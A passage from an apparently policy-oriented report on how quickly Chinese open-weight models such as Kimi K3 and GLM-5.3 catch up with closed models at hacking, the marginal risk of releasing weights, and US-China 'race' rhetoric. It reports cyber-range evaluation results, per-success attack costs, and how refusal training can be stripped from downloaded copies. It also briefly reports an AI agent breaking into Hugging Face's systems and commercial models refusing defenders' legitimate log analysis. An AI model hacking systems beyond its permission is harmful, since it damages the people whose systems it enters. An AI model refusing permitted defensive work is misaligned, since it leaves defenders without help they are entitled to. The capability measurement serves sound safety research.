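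UK AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Of these, 18 were suited to people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 to apprentices, 19 to practitioners and 8 to experts. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. V4 Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, a lag of five months. From the same results, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark placed V4 Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in *Import AI 465*, which would make the lag between five and eight months.

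The second kind of test used *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into step by step without help. The main one, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, with 32 steps from first entry to the goal. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

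The open models did worse on the ranges. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months. V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not itself been at the cyber frontier. This fits other evaluations, in which Chinese models trail further on long practical jobs than on short questions. But UK AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or just loses track of a long job.

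The open models were much cheaper at their developers' advertised prices.

| What UK AISI measured | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| A narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4 Pro: $0.28 |
| One 100-million-token run on a cyber range | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
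| One 100-million-token run on a cyber range | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | V4 Pro: $1.19 |

For the price of one run with Opus, someone could therefore make about 70 runs with V4 Pro. The extra runs help only if the model sometimes succeeds, rather than always stalling at the same step. The actual costs could also differ, since UK AISI ran the open models through other hosts.

The study has other limits. The ranges have no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that succeeds there might still fail against a well-protected company. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are. The claim that the lag has narrowed is based on only two models from 2026.

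Both open models matched closed models released in February 2026 or earlier. Then, in April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. The institute warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, a week after Moonshot launched the open model. On "The Last Ones", a 32-step cyber evaluation, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

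K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, which its average does not show. No open model in the earlier study had completed them all. The best American models did so in six or seven attempts out of ten. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can retry cheaply, and if a K3 run costs about as much as a GLM-5.2 run, ten attempts cost less than $500. But on a real network, the failed attempts might alert someone.

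K3 did worse at writing *exploits*, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. On the Chrome test described earlier, it gained full control of the target for none of the 41 flaws, while the best American models averaged 20.

The assessment was preliminary. The testers could run only some of their usual evaluations because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, and they based their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability on the Chrome test alone.

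The security company Irregular reached a similar conclusion by running its own copy of K3. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios. No publicly tested model, open or closed, had solved one at the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so in early 2026. K3 solved none of the challenges in Irregular's hardest set, which uses real targets.

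The weakness at exploits seen in K3 did not last long among Chinese models. In mid-August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On the exploit test, it trailed only those two among the models Z.ai compared. Z.ai seems to have fixed much of the problem by training for it, which weakens the theory that distillation explains why Chinese models were bad at hacking.

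Z.ai's figures suggest that GLM-5.3 is nearly level with the frontier, but in October Epoch AI found a lag of 6 to 7 months, using an index that combines several hacking tests. Counting back from August, that would put GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached in early 2026, before the April jump. UK AISI and Epoch use different tests, so Epoch's longer estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened, though it makes it hard to argue that the gap is still closing.

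Even a lagging model can be dangerous, because most targets do not have the most advanced defences. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates.

### Biology and known misuse

There is far less public evidence on biology. UK AISI warns against applying its results to other subjects, and Moonshot's launch results for K3 did not include a biology test. The model's download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists a score of 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, which includes some graduate-level biology questions. Fable 5 scored 92.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94.1%.

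So textbook knowledge has probably spread to open models almost completely. But multiple-choice questions are weak evidence of whether a model could help someone with laboratory work, where much of the difficulty is practical. The general lag of about four months isn't a reliable estimate for laboratory help either, because the lag in hacking can vary a lot with the test and change quickly when a company decides to train for the skill.

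Evidence of misuse is similarly lacking. The 2026 results above all come from tests rather than real attacks with open-weight models. An earlier confirmed case involved a much weaker model. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LAMEHUG that used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to write commands and then ran them on the victim's computer. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28.

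The malware used a copy of Qwen hosted on Hugging Face, so the host could find and block its requests. An attacker who runs a private copy leaves no such record. Anthropic and OpenAI can search their own logs for misuse and publish what they find, but nobody can do this for a downloaded model. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence of how many there have been.

Defenders also use open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

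### Would the capabilities spread anyway?

Open release is only one of the ways that capabilities spread. The alternatives give the recipient different things.

| Channel | What the recipient gets | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | The finished model | Chips to run it, or a host |
| Theft of weights | The finished model, for one thief at first | Chips to run it |
| Distillation | Examples of a model's answers | A model to train, and chips to train it |
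| Published papers | The method | Data, skilled staff and a full training run |
| Staff moving | Knowledge of what works and what fails | Data, chips and a full training run |

Open release may not make much difference to a rich AI company. Rivals can reproduce a new kind of model within months without its weights, as they did with o1. A company like ByteDance can train a strong model without downloading anyone else's. Open release can still save such a company time, as DeepSeek's published design did for Moonshot.

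The effect of releasing weights is hard to separate from that of publishing papers. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, Moonshot published K3's weights together with a technical report and some of the software it uses to train and run models. A rival that later improves its own training could have learned from any of these. Moonshot could also have published the report and kept the weights private.

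Open release matters much more to everyone who can't train a frontier model. A university, a small company or a criminal group can't use a paper whose method requires a training run costing tens of millions of dollars, but it can rent a server and run K3. The thousands of Qwen derivatives also depend on the released weights. Theft could have the same effect if the thief posted the files online, as happened with the first Llama, but a government or company that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself.

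No study has measured how much of the spread is due to open release alone. Researchers could study this by tracking two similar Chinese models, one open and one closed, and recording how long each capability takes to reach people outside the company. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed may allow a similar comparison, although Alibaba's smaller open models will make the effect of open release harder to isolate.

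Open release probably adds only modestly to the spread of capabilities for ordinary work, because anyone can already buy a better closed model. It mainly makes that work cheaper and more private. It adds more for things that closed companies refuse to sell, such as help with a cyberattack. People can get these capabilities without supervision once an open model has them, which on current evidence happens roughly half a year after the first closed model does.

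## Does withholding weights reduce the danger?

Keeping a model's weights private delays anyone who has no other way to get the same capability. It does little to stop a government that can build its own model, and it also delays people who would have used the model for defence. Withholding therefore helps most when attackers have few alternatives, or when it keeps out many casual attackers.

### The case for withholding

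A developer that keeps its weights private can still publish them later, but it can't take them back once they are published. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, treat this irreversibility as a defining feature of open release. Their framework is a joint project of the safety organization Concordia AI and Z.ai, which publishes its own flagship models.

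The developer can also no longer monitor use, close accounts or fix a fault for every user at once. A fix for downloaded copies reaches only the people who choose to install it.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't solve the problem, because people can remove that training from a copy they control. One person who does this can share the altered model with everyone else. Tse and colleagues add that refusals can also weaken by accident when someone fine-tunes a model on harmless data.

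The largest open models are so expensive to run and alter that the danger from them is expected to come mainly from well-resourced groups. The protection that high cost provides fades as smaller models catch up in capability.

### The case for release

Private use is the most familiar benefit of open weights, but they also matter for safety research. Some work on how models reason requires access to their internal numbers, which an API doesn't provide. Outsiders can check a developer's claims about an open model and attack it with the same tools a real attacker would have. Open models also give customers more suppliers, so fewer people depend on a handful of companies.

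Defenders sometimes need a model that no provider can switch off. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later identified the model mainly responsible as an internal research model it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial models they tried refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers.

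Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that nobody has run a matched comparison, so it isn't clear how much GLM-5.2 contributed. A provider could also give verified emergency teams a version with fewer refusals, which would solve this problem without publishing the weights. Hugging Face recommended that providers keep their safeguards and that defenders have a self-hosted model ready as a backup.

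Attackers may also gain more from open models than defenders do. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that an attacker needs only one working exploit, while defenders have to protect everything and can't yet fully trust AI tools in their most important systems. Early polling of experts suggests that attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term.

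### Marginal risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *marginal risk* as the danger that a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and other technology. If people can already download a model that gives the same help with an attack, publishing a second one adds little risk, even if both are dangerous.

Whether withholding weights reduces the danger depends heavily on what the open model is compared with. A developer that compares its open model with the best closed models may find no added risk, but closed models come with monitoring and refusals that an open model lacks. A developer that compares it with the last open model may miss how small increases add up. If each new release raises an attacker's chance of success by 3 percentage points, every developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little, but after ten releases the chance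 has risen by 30 points.

Zhang says developers often struggle to establish a shared baseline. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that it is still unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones.

### Who has to wait?

Commey built a mathematical model of one part of marginal risk, the delay that withholding causes. The model includes three groups. *Sophisticated attackers*, such as state agencies and organized criminals, can steal weights, distill a hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign release. *Opportunistic attackers* use whatever is easy to get. *Defenders* are spread across many organizations, which often have little money.

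A developer chooses between four policies: keeping the model on its own servers, giving it to selected defenders first and publishing it later, publishing it at once with safeguards, or publishing it at once with hardly any. These are the main variables, with values Commey chose for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| λS | Rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute, per year | 0.95 |
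| λD | The same rate for defenders | 0.70 |
| qS, qD | How much the model helps sophisticated attackers and defenders | 1.10, 0.95 |
| η | Extra protection from having many independent defenders | 0.55 |
| m | Harm per year from opportunistic attackers if there are no safeguards | 0.62 |
| δ | Share of that harm that removable safeguards prevent | 0.62 |
| f | Share of defensive value lost because safeguards get in the way | 0.13 |
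| I | One-time cost of being unable to recall the model | 0.38 with safeguards, 0.52 without |
| μ | Rate at which selected defenders put protection in place, per year | 2.50 |
| ρ | Discount rate, which makes early access count for more than late access | 0.35 |

A substitute is any model good enough for the task in question. Commey assumes that a group's chance of finding one stays constant over time, so the average wait is 1/λ years and the chance of having one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Release gives everyone the model immediately. The capability it adds by time t is therefore:

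q × e^(−λt)

The main result is that withholding gives sophisticated attackers more discounted time with the capability than defenders exactly when λS is greater than λD. In that case, if the model is equally useful to both groups, releasing the weights helps defenders more than attackers.

With Commey's rates, a time horizon of one year and equal usefulness (q = 1 for everyone), the numbers are:

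| Group | Average wait if the developer withholds | Chance of a substitute within a year | What release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 12.6 months | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 17.1 months | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | Near 0% | Nearly 100 points |

Release helps defenders 11 points more than it helps sophisticated attackers. But it helps opportunistic attackers most of all, because they had almost no other way to get the capability. Suppose that a point of capability prevents as much harm in defenders' hands as it causes in sophisticated attackers' hands. The 11-point advantage then disappears if opportunistic attackers cause more than about a ninth as much harm per point. (This leaves out the cost of being unable to recall the model, and benefits such as privacy and competition.)

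The result can also reverse if the rates change. If attackers find substitutes slowly (λS = 0.2) and defenders find them quickly (λD = 1.5), release adds 82 points for attackers and only 22 for defenders.

Commey also compared the four policies across 2,048 combinations of inputs. Publishing with safeguards was best in 44% of them, giving selected defenders early access in 31%, keeping the model hosted in 18% and publishing with hardly any safeguards in 7%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they aren't probabilities that a policy is right. With wider ranges, publishing with safeguards and keeping the model hosted were almost tied, at 33% and 32%. Commey's model is more useful for showing what someone would have to measure than for recommending a policy.

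### Why the lag doesn't give the answer

Withholding weights delays a particular attacker for as long as that attacker must wait for an adequate substitute from any source. The lag of open models in hacking, which UK AISI put at four to seven months in July, does not measure this delay because it only compares release dates.

That wait can be shorter than the lag if the attacker steals a model or gets past a closed model's safeguards. It can be longer if the attacker doesn't have the chips to run the open model, or if the model does well on the test but fails at the real task. Once they have a model, attackers still need to choose a target, break in and avoid detection. Likewise, a patch protects defenders only after somebody installs it. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long each group takes to find a substitute.

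The lag is an even worse guide to what would happen if the leading open-weight lab withheld its model. Attackers would then have to wait for the next lab to publish something similar, which could take a week or a year.

### Will Chinese labs release anyway?

One argument against American restraint is that withholding weights achieves nothing because Chinese labs will soon publish equally capable models. Commey's model offers a way to test this argument because it assigns a separate rate to each route to a substitute and sums the rates.

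Suppose an American company withholds a model and a Chinese lab publishes an equal one after 4.5 months on average, a rate of 2.67 per year. Kimi K3.1 Pro took about that long to match Claude Mythos 5 in UK AISI's hacking tests (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*). Suppose also that the attacker's other routes have a combined rate of 0.2 per year, an invented number. The total rate is then 2.87 per year, so the attacker's average wait is 4.2 months. If Chinese labs never published, it would be five years. Chinese releases therefore remove most of the delay, but four months can still be useful if defenders spend them fixing their systems.

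The argument is strongest when an equally capable open model is already available. Withholding a second one then denies some defenders a tool without hindering attackers. The argument is also fairly strong when the main worry is the Chinese government, which can use Chinese models without American weights.

The argument that withholding weights does little to reduce the danger is much weaker when the American model is clearly ahead. UK AISI's hardest simulated network has no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while K3.1 Pro failed in all 12 attempts. Publishing Astra's weights would therefore give attackers a capability that K3.1 Pro lacks. Chinese labs could also build on those weights, which would probably speed up their next releases.

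The argument also assumes that Chinese labs will publish their weights whatever happens, but Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. China's draft export controls would restrict AI tools for finding software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot defended publishing K3.1 Pro partly by saying the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If Moonshot sticks to that standard, an American company could delay Moonshot's next release by holding back a dangerous model. But nothing forces Moonshot to stick to it, and other labs may not share it.

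### Filtering the training data

Developers can try to make a model safe to publish by removing dangerous material from its training data. A model trained without that material is harder to misuse than one trained on it and then trained to refuse.

The best evidence comes from biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained models on data that excluded text about biology topics with both peaceful and harmful uses. The models kept their general abilities but did poorly on proxy tests of biological weapons knowledge. They still did poorly after up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training intended to restore that knowledge.

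An attacker could get around filtered training data by training the model for longer, or by giving it the missing information when using it. Filtering may also work less well for hacking than for biology, because dangerous biology depends partly on specific facts that developers can leave out, while hacking relies on the same skills as ordinary programming.

### Testing the worst case

Developers of open models can also modify their own model as a malicious user might, then test the result before deciding whether to publish it. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous it could become.

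According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, already available to download, did about as well. OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities, but the company still published the weights. The comparison with other open models suggests the release added little risk, at least as measured by this test.

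A test of this kind shows what one team could do with the methods of its time, but people can keep using the weights as methods improve. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal danger but can't establish safety. That same month, Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer that plans to publish its weights has to decide beforehand whether such doubts are acceptable, because it can't respond to them later with more monitoring, as it could with a closed model.

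Tse and colleagues therefore want open models to face stricter limits than closed ones. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose several levels of access. A developer would move to a more open level only when it had credible evidence of safety. Under both proposals, someone still has to judge how much evidence is enough.

### Staged access and waiting for defenders

A developer can offer a model through its own service first and publish the weights later. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and published its largest version 264 days later. Such a delay gives the developer time to watch for misuse and gives outsiders time to run tests.

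Chinese labs' delays are often too short for much of this. The American and British testers published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 four days before its weights came out. UK AISI published its results for K3.1 Pro on December 8, more than a month after the weights came out and too late to affect Moonshot's decision.

Giving a model to selected defenders before everyone else helps only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the probability of this as:

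μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

Here τ is the length of the head start in years. With the illustrative rates from the table, defenders need 4.8 months on average. A head start of 4.5 months works 53% of the time, and a year works 70% of the time. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and attackers are quick (λS = 4), a year works only 11% of the time, and even an unlimited head start would barely improve that.

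In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Within a month, UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). An American rival therefore shortened Anthropic's head start well before any Chinese lab did. GPT-5.5 was still a closed model, so OpenAI could monitor its users.

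There is little evidence on how well defenders use the extra time. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that reports software flaws found with AI to the government and operators of critical infrastructure. Gold Eagle had started accepting and ranking reports, but the announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone fixed the flaws.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's developers noticed that K3.1 Pro was getting better at hacking as they gave it more post-training. They traced the improvement to security material in the general data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. They removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks. The company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

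To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the removals. Both had up to three attempts per task to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other open models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
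| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |

The removals doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without them, K3.1 Pro would have improved on K3 by 57 percentage points, so they prevented only about a sixth of the gain, and the model Moonshot published is still much better at hacking than K3.

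The effect may have been small because Moonshot intervened late, since K3.1 Pro started with whatever K3 had already learned. *Deep Ignorance* filtered its data from the start.

The best outside evidence since November 4 is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The institute used three new simulated networks and switched off Mythos 5's safeguards. The first is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, and the model starts inside it. The second makes the model break in from outside through a vulnerable website. Faisal reports these results:

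| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Company network, starting inside | Completed 3 of 10 attempts | Completed 2 of 10 |
| Company network, starting outside | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed none, reaching step 21 of 23 at best |
| Well-secured network with no known way in | Completed none of 12 | Completed none of 12 |

With so few attempts, the differences between the models could easily be luck. Each successful K3.1 Pro run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker would spend about $140 per success on the first network and $420 on the second. As in UK AISI's earlier tests, the networks had no active defenders.

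K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of the tasks, so an attacker wouldn't need to remove its safeguards. GPT-6 Astra did better, which supports Moonshot's narrower claim that it wasn't extending the absolute frontier. But trailing a closed model doesn't make the marginal risk small, because that risk depends on what people could already download. V4.1-Flash, which was already available to download, did slightly better on Moonshot's own test, but on UK AISI's networks, K3.1 Pro was the first open model to reach the level of Mythos 5.

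UK AISI didn't test exploit writing, the skill that Moonshot says it reduced. It also ran K3.1 Pro through an API, so its results don't show whether further training could restore what Moonshot removed. The Chrome test that Kimi K3 did so badly on would be an obvious way to check the new model's exploit skills. It is harder to confirm that the removals caused the 9.5-point difference, because outsiders would also need the version of K3.1 Pro that Moonshot kept private.

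## Who describes AI development as a race, and what do they argue from it?

Much of the American debate about chips, open weights and safety rules starts from the claim that the United States is racing China to build the most powerful AI. Executives and officials have said this since about 2017, but they disagree about what the race is for and have used the claim to argue for contradictory policies.

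### From sales pitch to federal policy

In 2017, China's State Council said it aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials the same year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

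Transformer, an online publication about AI, argues that the industry has promoted the idea of a race because it helps companies win contracts and avoid regulation. Transformer discloses that its main funder also supports research groups that influenced the Biden administration's chip controls, so it isn't neutral either.

The idea of a race to AGI caught on in Washington after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known version in 2024, in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that AI far beyond human ability would give its owner a decisive military and economic advantage, and that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake. He wanted the United States to spend a trillion dollars on computing power and energy. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in chips, data centers and energy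 companies and now manages over $1.5 billion, so he stands to make a lot of money if the country takes his advice.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente strategy" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which a group of democracies would build powerful AI quickly and keep advanced chips from their rivals. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits in return for becoming democracies. Countries that refused would face a stronger, AI-equipped military.

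In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) advised Congress to race to AGI. The first of 32 recommendations in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. AI, cloud and data center companies would get multiyear government contracts, and the Defense Secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defense procurement. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

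The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reported that the commission also described the two countries as "neck and neck". That description covered critical and emerging technologies in general, with the leader varying from one technology to the next, so it isn't evidence that China was running an AGI project of its own.

The White House described AI development as a race in the title of its main AI policy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, released on July 23, 2025. *Winning the Race* (2025), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, counts over 90 recommendations in the plan, all meant to achieve "global dominance" in AI.

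By then, however, the administration was describing a race to spread American technology around the world rather than a race to AGI. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack".

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, would not count this as a race at all, because it has no finish line. (They point out that there is no GDP race either.) They find that the case for racing to AGI usually rests on four assumptions:

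- AGI is technically possible soon.
- Whoever controls it, while competitors do not, can dominate everyone else.
- A country's security and prosperity depend heavily on who that is.
- Someone else is already racing, or probably will.

Sacks's version treats AI as an export industry in which the United States wants the largest market share, so it needs none of the four. In a March 2026 paper for the commission, Luong also moved away from the idea of a single finish line, describing open models and industrial data as alternative routes to AI leadership.

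### One premise, opposite policies

Aschenbrenner expected the government to take over AGI development within a few years, because he thought a technology this important to the country's survival needs military-grade security and a startup can't keep its secrets from Chinese spies. Under the commission's milder plan, the government would pay private companies and give them priority. The main danger of either plan is how China would respond. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, if a country believes that a rival's AGI would let the rival dominate it, it has a reason to attack before the AGI is finished. An openly declared crash program would encourage that belief.

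Amodei concludes instead that Washington should tighten its chip controls. He argues that powerful AI takes a lot of computing power, which China is short of, so denying China chips protects the American lead. Sacks and Nvidia also described a race, but argued for selling China more chips. Sacks would rather have Chinese AI running on American hardware than give China a reason to build its own. That is the best objection to Amodei's policy, though Huawei's shortage of memory chips weakens it in the short term. The administration has acted on both arguments in the same year, loosening the rules on Nvidia's H200 in January and restricting Chinese companies' use of chips abroad in November.

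Others want the United States to win the race by releasing open-weight models. In August 2026, after reports that Chinese officials might restrict foreign access to their country's best models, Hsu, in *China's AI Has Winning Formula*, expected the US government to respond with its own ban and argued that the United States and its allies should instead build and deploy their own open-weight models at scale. The Action Plan also supports open models. AGORA's unofficial copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), describes them as having "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research. However, Chinese labs can download American open-weight models too, so releasing one that was clearly ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro would give away the lead that the chip controls are meant to protect.

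In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei also suggested that if democracies were clearly ahead, they could use part of their lead to learn how models work before building much more powerful ones. The White House's Action Plan called for government research on interpretability and control too, but its reason was that the military can't rely on systems whose behaviour it can't predict.

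The problem with Amodei's idea is that no single company controls the American lead over China. Within a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview at hacking. If Anthropic had paused for six months to study its model, OpenAI would have overtaken it long before any Chinese lab caught up. Using a national lead for safety therefore requires either an agreement among the American companies or a law, and many people who talk about a race oppose such laws.

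### The case for fewer rules, and "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Companies and politicians have most often used the race to argue against regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in May 2025, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the White House that state laws could undermine national security, in a submission that mentioned China more than 30 times. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The House of Representatives voted in 2025 for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the measure did not become law. The White House proposed in the Action Plan to steer federal AI money away from states with rules it considered burdensome.

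The legal scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this way of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice": win first, and deal with the safety problems later. He says it makes sense only if all three of these are true:

1. A burst of unregulated speed produces a lead that lasts.
2. Safety rules slow developers down enough to matter.
3. Getting there first adds more to a country's security than rushing takes away.

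He disputes the first by citing ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. A percentage gap is hard to interpret, but estimates of the gap in months support his point just as well. He argues that if a lead lasts only a few months, a country that gives up oversight to get it accepts permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

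His evidence on the second is weaker because most of it comes from other industries. For example, a British scheme that lets financial companies test products under supervision cut the time to authorization by 40%. He also cites the US Food and Drug Administration, whose median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 months after Congress funded faster reviews. Even 9.9 months is longer than nearly every estimate of China's lag, so an AI regulator that took that long to review a single model could use up the entire American lead.

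Abiri finds the same pattern in China, though to a lesser extent. When Beijing finalized its rules on generative AI in July 2023, it dropped the draft's blanket licensing and a requirement that outputs be accurate, but kept security assessments and political censorship. He acknowledges that the evidence on Beijing's motives is circumstantial because officials deliberate in secret.

He also uses the Chinese rules in two ways that are hard to reconcile. He treats their loosening as an example of deregulation, but he also uses their strictness to show that American companies do not face an unregulated rival. Regulators delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months, for instance. Both points can be true, and together they suggest that the race has weakened Chinese regulation in minor ways without removing it.

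The race also makes binding international rules harder to agree on, because each government worries that a limit will hurt it more than its rival. According to Abiri, governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain firmly committed only to meeting again.

The usual reply is that falling behind is a security risk in itself. In 2023, Amodei told Congress that pausing American AI development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in 2026, writing that "the real threat to AI safety" was another country setting the global standard. This reply has some merit, because a country whose rival has better hacking tools is exposed until it catches up. By Abiri's own account, capabilities also spread quickly, so American rules can't keep them out of China for long.

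But the reply is a much better argument against stopping development than against testing models. A lead of a few months in hacking is useful mainly because it gives defenders time to fix their systems before attackers get the same tools. Somebody has to test the model and warn the defenders, and many of the proposed rules are meant to make that happen. The case for dropping the rules is strongest if the first country to build AGI could permanently dominate the others, because even a few weeks could then decide the outcome.

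### How people used Kimi K3

Kimi K3's release on July 16, 2026 gave all of these groups new material for their arguments. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared the "commanding lead" gone, mostly because K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. In a broader text ranking by the same company that tested front-end coding, K3 finished ahead of Opus 4.8, which was no longer Anthropic's best model. The headline went well beyond this evidence. Other estimates put K3 between one and six months behind, and it was much weaker at hacking.

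Axios wrote that Washington could conclude from the release both that tougher safety rules might slow American labs just as China sped up and that looser ones might lead those labs to release something dangerous. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described officials as unsure how tightly to control American models, whether to restrict Chinese ones and how to get other countries to use American technology.

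People who describe AI development as a race have different races in mind and draw different conclusions. A commentator in Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* said the race was partly about who uses the models, which makes K3's price as important as its test scores. By September 2026, The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* was presenting Chinese open models as theft that undermined the roughly $700 billion American companies would spend on AI infrastructure that year.

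A smaller gap should weaken Amodei's case for using the lead for safety, because there is less of a lead to use. It makes little difference to the case for deregulation, because opponents of rules say the country has a lead to protect when the gap looks large and no time to lose when it looks small.

### What the government did in 2026

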